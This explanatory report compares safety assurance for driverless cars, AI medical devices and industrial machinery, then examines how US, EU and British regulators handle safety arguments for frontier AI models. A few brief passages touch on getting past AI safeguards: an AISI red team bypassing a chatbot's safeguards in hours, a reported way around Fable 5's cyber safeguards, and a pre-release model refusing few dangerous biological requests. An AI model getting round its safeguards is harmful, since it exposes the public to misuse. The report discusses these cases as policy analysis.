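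The safety case must cover the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety, which would include the staff who assist it remotely. According to UL, required topics include risk analysis, the design process, testing, software tool reliability, data integrity, and how the vehicle interacts with people who aren't driving it. The company must also keep a hazard log.

When a tyre bursts in an ordinary car, the driver pulls over. The UL 4600 standard requires the company to explain who or what does this when there is no driver. If a company claims that its car will stop for a police officer directing traffic, it would need to show how often the software recognises hand signals at night and in the rain, and explain what the car does when the software misses one. The standard includes long lists of prompts to remind engineers of situations they might forget, and engineers are expected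 to add their own.

UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the standard's requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, and experts from the development team can make the technical assessment. The company doesn't have to publish the case. A company could therefore meet the standard with a careful argument for too low a level of safety, and outsiders might never find out.

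Among older vehicle standards, ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software, and ISO 21448 covers systems that perform badly even though nothing has broken. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers both insufficient for self-driving cars, partly because machine-learning software behaves probabilistically.

In the United States, the states largely decide whether such a car may drive on public roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for public use. A separate commission decides whether the company may charge passengers. Miles driven at one stage serve as evidence for the next, while a safety driver or a small fleet limits the harm from early mistakes. The state can also narrow a permit later, for example to certain roads.

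### Uber and Cruise

Arizona had few such stages when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. The company had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

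When one of Uber's self-driving test cars crashed, its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber relied on the driver to catch the software's mistakes, but about five months earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

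Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had gone through California's approval stages, and in August 2023 it received permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and had not initially disclosed the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, often over a poor internet connection, and had not described the dragging aloud. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

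Cruise's permit depended on the DMV trusting what the company told it. A fault in how a car behaves after a collision is serious but can often be fixed. But once officials doubt the company's account of one crash, they also have reason to doubt its other evidence.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has much the largest public record. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities:

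| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |

The first row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because the count is so small, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8. Even if the human rate is exactly right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which would be a large improvement at either end.

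An independent study mostly supports Waymo's safety claims. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers removed duplicate reports and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco, it had only 35% fewer crashes than human drivers, and in Austin, where the sample was small, its crash rate was 4% higher.

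Independent evidence on safety is not keeping up with the miles driven. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total at over 220 million miles by March, so the company drove roughly 50 million miles in three months, as many as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied over four years. IIHS concluded that federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

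Waymo's total is also close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test of death rates would require. But Waymo's miles were driven with many versions of its software, so they don't meet the conditions of that test.

### Recalls that did not settle the problem

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, where the company had most of its trouble in 2026. It paused freeway trips in several cities in May to improve how its cars handle construction zones. In June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because some had driven into closed zones, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). It later resumed freeway trips.

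Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to pass police who were slowing traffic. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury, so they would not have changed Waymo's crash rates even if those rates had included freeways.

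On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. It called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incursions had continued despite earlier corrective action, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The restriction applies to both the public-use and the driverless-testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo must now provide evidence that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely. The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway trips everywhere, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

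Later that month Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, apparently covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had fixed one of the faults before filing the notice. Its remedy for the freeway problem so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo changed its software to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses, but reports of such incidents continued. Federal regulators are investigating whether the change worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

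A recall to replace a faulty bolt usually solves the problem. A software update can reach a whole fleet far faster than mechanics could, but the company still has to show that the new version behaves better. Waymo's cars had eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days, or about one every 3.6 days. By the rule of three, Waymo would need 11 days of the same freeway driving without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and 109 days to show that it had fallen to a tenth. It can't do that driving while its cars are banned, so the first evidence will have to come from simulation, closed tracks or, if the state permits it, cars with safety drivers.

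California's permits limited the damage. Two days after the last three closed-lane incidents, the state barred Waymo only from the roads where the problem occurred. Waymo's large service on other roads continued. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September. But the state had let the company back onto freeways after the first pause with a fix that later failed.

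### American, British and UN rules

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, writes safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their cars meet them. The agency does not approve cars before sale, but it can investigate and order recalls. A car can therefore carry passengers while NHTSA is still requesting the evidence behind its certification. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which lack the usual permanent steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), dated the same day, opened an inquiry into the data behind Tesla's certification. The agency is examining, among other things, how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the car.

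The agency is both loosening and adding rules. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports. In July its head said it would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). These changes need not lower the safety standard, because a pedal that nobody will press adds little safety. The government is also developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), and in July it urged developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances.

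NHTSA has fewer people to do this. Its staff fell 30%, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). These figures cover the whole agency, including people who work on fuel economy. The Detroit News gives 805 for fiscal 2024, citing a budget document, and 675 for 2023, so the agency is now smaller than it was before its last expansion. The agency was slow even before it lost staff. By 2022 it had finished six of the 22 rules Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, all six late.

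The pending BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill introduced in May 2026, would require makers of driverless commercial trucks to produce a safety case, arguing with evidence that their trucks are at least as safe as trucks without automated driving. UL Standards & Engagement supports the bill and recommends its own standard for these safety cases. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that campaigners were still petitioning Democrats in mid-November to abandon the wider bill.

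Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a government authority must authorise a self-driving vehicle in advance, and a company becomes legally responsible for how it drives. The safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". That is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, the average American crash rate, which includes drunk and sleepy drivers. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, but it chose to allow pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026 under separate permits.

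UN vehicle regulations, which many countries in Europe and Asia apply, also require approval before sale. Since 2021 they have covered systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for fully automated driving and sent it forward for a vote planned for June. Under the draft, a manufacturer would need a safety management system and a safety case, and would have to monitor its cars in service. Authorities would receive the safety case, which American federal rules let a company keep to itself, but they would also need enough skilled people to review it.

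### Clearing a medical device and its updates

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the company's answers. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through a different process, and the riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

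Comparison with an existing device saves time because the company often doesn't need a new clinical trial. But the quality of the evidence then depends on the older device. If that device was never tested on patients in a proper study, the new one may not be either.

A medical device that uses machine learning can improve with new data, but a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new clearance. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it wants to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks. If a change stays within the plan and passes its tests, the company can release it without another application.

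Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanner models. Each new version would have to find at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. The company could immediately release any version that met these conditions. The plan would not cover a version that also looked for tumours or read children's scans for the first time.

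If the company made four such updates a year and the FDA took 90 days to review each, the plan would save 360 days of review. The company still has to test each update and keep the test reliable. If engineers try 20 retrained versions on the same scans and ship the best, that version may have passed partly by luck, and they would need to test it on new scans to find out.

### Early recalls of AI devices

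The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had about 1,250 entries in July 2025. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025, compared an earlier version of the list with the agency's recall records. Of 950 devices authorised by November 2024, 60 (6.3%) had been recalled, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, followed by delays or loss of function.

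About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. This fits the idea that devices go on sale before anyone has found their faults, but the timing is weaker evidence than it looks because many AI devices are recent. A device authorised in 2023, for example, could not have had a recall in its third year by November 2024. Some of the devices are large scanners with a small AI component, so their recalls may have nothing to do with the AI.

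Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. The researchers suggested that investor pressure to launch quickly might explain the difference. Larger companies also sell more units, so faults in their devices have more chances to appear. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar devices with and without prior clinical studies and measure how much hospitals used each.

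A recall is also a sign that monitoring works. If a faulty device never appears in the records, that may be because nobody noticed.

### Note-taking tools in the NHS

A clearance requirement has no effect if hospitals use products that have not been cleared. In June 2025 Sky News reported that NHS England had written to hospitals and doctors' practices about AI tools that listen to consultations and write the notes. NHS England warned that tools which did not meet NHS requirements were still widely used, listed risks to patients' safety and data, and told organisations to stop using those tools.

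A program that only transcribes a medical consultation carries little medical risk of its own, but one that summarises the conversation may leave out an allergy or record a drug that the doctor decided against. Under NHS England's guidance, summarising probably makes the product a medical device. NHS England set the lowest class of device as the minimum, but that class requires little outside checking because manufacturers declare for themselves that they meet the rules.

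*The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review of 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, found that pressure to deploy quickly can displace both governance and assurance, and that AI in engineered systems gets far more scrutiny than consumer or ordinary business software. Consumer and business products can still end up in settings that need the greater scrutiny. For example, a doctor with a subscription and a phone can deploy a note-taking tool in an afternoon.

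### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a way to give an AI system more authority in stages. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews every prescription afterwards. After that, a doctor reviews only a weekly sample.

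If the first 100 prescriptions were all correct, the rule of three would put the error rate below 3% with 95% confidence. After 500 with no errors, the limit would be 0.6%. That may be tolerable for a mild skin cream, but a drug that can stop the heart would need a lower limit and therefore far more than 500 prescriptions.

The last stage produces evidence much more slowly. Suppose the service grows to 1,000 patients a week, 0.6% of them get the wrong treatment, and a doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week. Six patients a week would receive a wrong prescription, but the doctor's sample would include one in only about 11% of weeks. The doctor would need about nine weeks on average to find the first, and by then more than 50 patients would have had the wrong treatment. Increasing the sample as the number of patients grew would help, as would checking unusual cases more often than routine ones.

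The thresholds should also depend on results. If review loosened after 100 patients regardless of what the doctor found, the stage would measure little more than the number of patients seen. A better rule would allow the next step only after 100 prescriptions with no serious error, and would return to full review if a serious error appeared later or the company changed the model.

### Functional safety in machinery

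In a factory, functional safety means that a protective function works when someone needs it. One example is a sensor that stops a robot arm when a person comes within reach. The main international standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. For a function in frequent or continuous use, they correspond to these rates of dangerous failure:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one failure in |
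|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 10 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 100 million hours |

Engineers choose the level from the severity and likelihood of the harm. They can calculate a failure rate from test data for parts that wear out, but software fails because of mistakes in its specification or code. The standard therefore prescribes methods for avoiding and finding these mistakes, with stricter methods at higher levels.

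Learned software fits this badly because its behaviour comes from data rather than written rules, and gaps in the data carry over into that behaviour. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) explains that traditional safety arguments rely on proving that a system's behaviour is predictable and safe throughout. AI development methods also differ greatly from those that conventional standards recommend. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

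The required failure rates are just as hard to meet. Suppose a person walks within reach of a robot ten times an hour, and a learned camera system misses one person in 10,000. That is very good image recognition, but it means one miss every 1,000 hours, a thousand times the rate level 2 allows. Proving by testing alone that a system meets the level 2 limit would take three million hours without a failure, or almost three and a half years with a hundred machines running day and night.

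The usual solution is to leave the safety function to a simpler device. A learned camera system can plan the robot's path and slow it down early when people approach, while a conventional laser scanner cuts the power if anyone gets too close. The safety claim then depends on the scanner, which engineers can assess in the ordinary way, and the factory can update the camera system freely as long as the update can't affect the scanner. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same arrangement for high-stakes uses of AI.

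A conventional safety system can't guard a learned component when only that component can recognise the danger. A laser scanner can detect that something is in front of a car, but not that a police officer is waving the car back. For such functions, the Institution of Engineering and Technology proposes an alternative safety argument with ten "pillars of assurance", including hazard analysis, data, security, human factors and maintenance. Engineers would use it alongside IEC 61508 and justify each departure from the usual methods. The Institution acknowledges that there is no consensus on good practice yet, and that following its guide may not be enough to comply with the law.

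Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, goes further and says in her slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, that generative AI, which produces text or images, should never be in safety-critical systems. A ban would be easy to check and would need no new theory of evidence. But it would also exclude uses where the alternative is a slower or less attentive human. Waymo's cars are not chatbots, but their record is a reason to compare a learned system with what it replaces.

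From January 2027, new EU machinery rules are due to require an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving, learned behaviour. This will delay the release of such products and probably make the separate scanner more attractive to manufacturers.

### What each sector gains and loses in speed

| Sector | Where it gains speed | What that costs |
|---|---|---|
| American driverless cars | Companies certify their own vehicles and update a whole fleet at once | Some faults appear first on public roads, and a fix may fail too |
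| American medical devices | Comparison with older devices, and updates approved in advance | Some devices go on sale without clinical trials, and new uses need a new application |
| Industrial machinery | Learned software outside the safety function can change freely | Learned software rarely performs the safety function itself |

Of the three sectors, industrial machinery has best kept safety assurance in step with deployment, mainly by limiting what learned software may do. Medical devices are each checked before sale, but early recalls show that the check misses some faults, and AI note-taking tools show that some products avoid it altogether. Among driverless car companies, one has strong evidence of safety on ordinary streets. Twice in a year, however, freeway driving went ahead before the evidence supported it, and the federal regulator lost almost a third of its staff while the fleets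 grew.

In all three sectors, engineers know roughly what each product is for, so they can collect representative test data, such as a set of brain scans. Developers of general-purpose AI can't do that for every use, but they can still apply some of the same methods.

Change control plans could cover individual properties of a model, though not everything it does. A developer might commit in advance that each new version will refuse dangerous biological requests at least as often as the last. The pre-release variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused only 2.1% of one kind of request would have failed that condition, whatever its other scores. The plan would not help with abilities that nobody had thought to list.

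Staged deployment carries over best to AI products with a particular use. An agent that handles refunds can start with small refunds, all of them reviewed, as Utah's AI started with skin creams. The developer of a general-purpose model can limit the number of users or the model's tools, but if 10,000 users mostly write emails, the developer learns little about what the model will do for someone who connects it to a laboratory. Each stage would have to specify the permitted uses as well as the number of users, as California does when it permits driving on city streets but not on freeways.

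Separate guards work where software can recognise a forbidden action, such as a payment above $500 or a connection to an outside server. They are much less useful against bad advice, because a guard would need much of the same medical knowledge as the model to recognise bad medical advice reliably.

Recalls could be faster for AI than for any physical product, since a company can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, but it can't recall a model whose files people have already downloaded. Regulators would also need to know how much people use each model to calculate its incident rate. IIHS could calculate Waymo's crash rate only because the company volunteered its mileage, and AI developers would similarly need to publish how many tasks their systems performed and of what kind.

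## How regulators receive safety arguments

Unlike makers of medical devices, developers of general-purpose AI mostly don't have to wait for a regulator's decision before a release. California requires them to publish their safety arguments, and the European Union requires them to file those arguments with regulators. The US government has an unpublished arrangement that it describes as voluntary, though critics say it is licensing.

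### Publishing, filing and waiting for acceptance

Suppose a developer argues that its new model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the tests behind the argument were too easy. If the developer only has to publish the argument, outside experts may notice the mistake, provided the published version describes the tests, but the model will probably be on sale by then. If the developer has to file the argument with an authority, officials can see confidential evidence and ask for more, but customers may already be using the model during the review. If the authority has to accept the argument before release, officials who find the mistake can stop the release.

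The main rules for general-purpose AI fit these arrangements only roughly. In early December 2026 they stood as follows:

| Rule | Status | Who receives what | When | If the evidence is poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The public gets a summary, a state office gets incident reports | By release day | Fines for breaking the rules, but not for a weak argument |
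| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, with a new state office | Much as in California | Larger fines for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The EU AI Office gets a full report | By release day, or up to 15 business days later | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the market |
| AISI's testing in Britain | Voluntary | AISI gets the model | Whatever time the company allows | Advice to the company |
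| American framework | Officially voluntary, unpublished | Federal agencies get the model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | No published consequence |

AISI and the American agencies mainly receive a model rather than an argument about it, so they may find faults that the developer missed. But a few weeks of testing a model won't show them how well the company monitors its own agents, or why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A written argument can cover both, although its reader has to trust the developer's evidence or have a way to check it.

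### California and New York

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The larger developers must publish a safety framework. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

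Most of the experts who read a developer's safety report work outside the government, in universities, research groups and rival companies. They can't stop a release, and the law gives them no time to read the report before it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives some material that the public doesn't. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it, normally within 15 days, and large developers regularly send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The office's main experience is with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it would probably need help to judge a technical claim about a model.

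The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A large developer violates the law if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or ignores its own framework. A developer that honestly publishes a poor argument has complied with the law. The fine is small for a large developer. One with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Public proof that it had lied about a test would probably cost it more than the fine.

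Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York has already adopted much of California's approach. Its RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and an office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

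The federal government may still try to overturn these laws. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a December 2025 order that directs several federal agencies to act against state AI rules. Some Republicans had already tried and failed to block such rules through Congress. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

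### The EU AI Office

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. Signing the Code of Practice is one way to show that they do.

For each such model, a signatory must give the AI Office a report by the day of release explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. A signatory acting in good faith can send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. That delay is longer than three of the four gaps between OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026, so the next version could be on sale before the full report on the previous one arrived.

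The AI Office can ask for more information, test the model itself and call on outside experts. If it isn't satisfied, it can require changes, restrict the model or have the company withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

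The AI Office has no deadline for reading a report, and if it doesn't respond, that doesn't mean it has accepted the argument. Reviewing reports from the whole industry would take an estimated 96 full-time reviewers, more than double the staff of the office's safety unit. The office will probably have to read some reports closely and skim others, and a company can't know in advance how closely its own will be read.

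Filing rules can still change which risks developers look for. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match both SB 53 and the European code. The framework covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks that signatories to the code must assess. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group process covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI, so a framework written only for the company's own use could have left manipulation out.

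### Why technical standards arrive late

The EU's AI Act also has rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. They require accuracy and human oversight, for example, but a law can't specify how to measure accuracy for every product. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has requested and then endorsed, authorities presume the company meets the matching part of the law.

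The Commission requested these standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The Act did not become final until 2024, so the committees spent their first year working towards a law that could still change. They missed the deadline. With the high-risk rules due to start before companies had the standards, the EU postponed them:

| High-risk AI | Original start | Current start |
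|---|---|---|
| Separate uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Part of the delay arises because company engineers, public officials and campaigners from many countries have to agree on the text of each standard. National bodies comment and vote on it, the committee revises it, and the Commission checks the result against the law. This process protects smaller companies and the public from a standard that one large firm has written for itself, but each round can take months.

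Safety standards are harder to write for AI agents than for brakes. Engineers could write a brake standard after decades of measuring how brakes fail. They have no comparable record for an AI agent that reads job applications and writes to candidates, and they disagree about how to test one. The people who know most about such tests are also in demand at AI companies and government institutes, and serving on a standards committee leaves them less time for testing.

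At the rate METR reported in November, AI systems' time horizons would grow about 22-fold during the 16 months by which the EU postponed its rules for hiring and credit scoring ($2^{16/3.6} \approx 22$). A standard that named particular benchmarks would probably be obsolete by the time it took effect. A standard that required companies to list their hazards, choose suitable tests and justify the choice would last longer, but it would leave more to the judgment of whoever reviews the result, and skilled reviewers are scarce.

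The Code of Practice for general-purpose models took under a year to write, partly because it is written at a more general level. The final text still came out ten weeks late, on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties it explains took effect.

The postponement gives companies time to prepare and means they don't have to guess what the standards will contain. It also lets them deploy hiring and credit systems for another 16 months without the evidence the Act will eventually require. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but they mostly give people a remedy after something has gone wrong.

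### The American order and the withdrawal of two models

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. The order, published as *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gives federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would therefore seem to fall outside the framework.

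Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. They can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which receive the model early partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public release may come later still. An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, but industry representatives said this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

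The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways risky models could escape review. Major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The order also relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who would pay for the work.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that on 12 June the department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". This included foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic. The company switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

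According to Anthropic's account in an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. No AI model has perfect safeguards, and AISI's red team got past those of one leading chatbot in about six hours. A bypass alone can't justify a withdrawal, because hardly any model could then stay on sale. The government would have to show how much harm this bypass made possible, and it published no such argument.

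The administration then asked OpenAI to restrict a launch in advance, the first time the government had asked this of an American AI company. On 24 June, Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traces the request to talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

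OpenAI complied and opened a limited preview on 26 June, but it did not want such a process to become the long-term norm, according to the intelligence company Stratfor. The same day, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared it to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company throughout (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, 12 days after the preview began.

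In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Within days, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) called for more information about it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the group Protect Democracy requested records about the framework and sued in September to enforce the request.

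### Whether this amounts to licensing

*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, presents the order as a way to advance innovation and strengthen cyber defence. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

Conner calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) and explains the reasoning at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). No single step created a licence, but through the combined steps the government decided what standard a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so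 its consent is poor evidence that it felt free to refuse.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which has different politics, reached a similar view. Its 26 June 2026 post, *What Should Be Done*, argues that the order created an involuntary approval system and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed this.

The framework doesn't legally require a licence, meaning permission that a company must have before it acts. But a company deciding whether to launch has to consider what officials will do if it ignores them, and after 12 June it knew that they could take a model off the market within a day. In practice, the critics have the stronger argument about those two months. It is harder to tell whether their argument still holds, because outsiders can't read the framework. If a developer openly refused a request and kept its model on sale, that would be good evidence that the system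 is voluntary.

An ordinary licence also comes with rules that applicants can read. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports criticism that the administration had created "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", and suspicion that a long feud with Anthropic mattered more than the model's abilities. The Pentagon had been trying since February to designate the company a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could use the same power to favour a political party or a friendly company. It accepts, however, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

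A more basic problem with the secrecy is that a developer can't prepare a safety case for a standard it hasn't seen. If officials explained which evidence persuaded them to restore Fable 5, other companies could collect the same evidence before their own releases.

### Britain's testers and the question of access

AISI has more testing expertise than most authorities but less legal power than any with rules to enforce, and companies decide which models it receives. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Anthropic's new model was its second in a month that AISI would not receive, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

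*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) records that AISI regained access after 17 days. The interruption was longer than at least one of the gaps between OpenAI's releases that autumn. It showed that an agreement with a company may not be enough to keep access if the company's own government objects.

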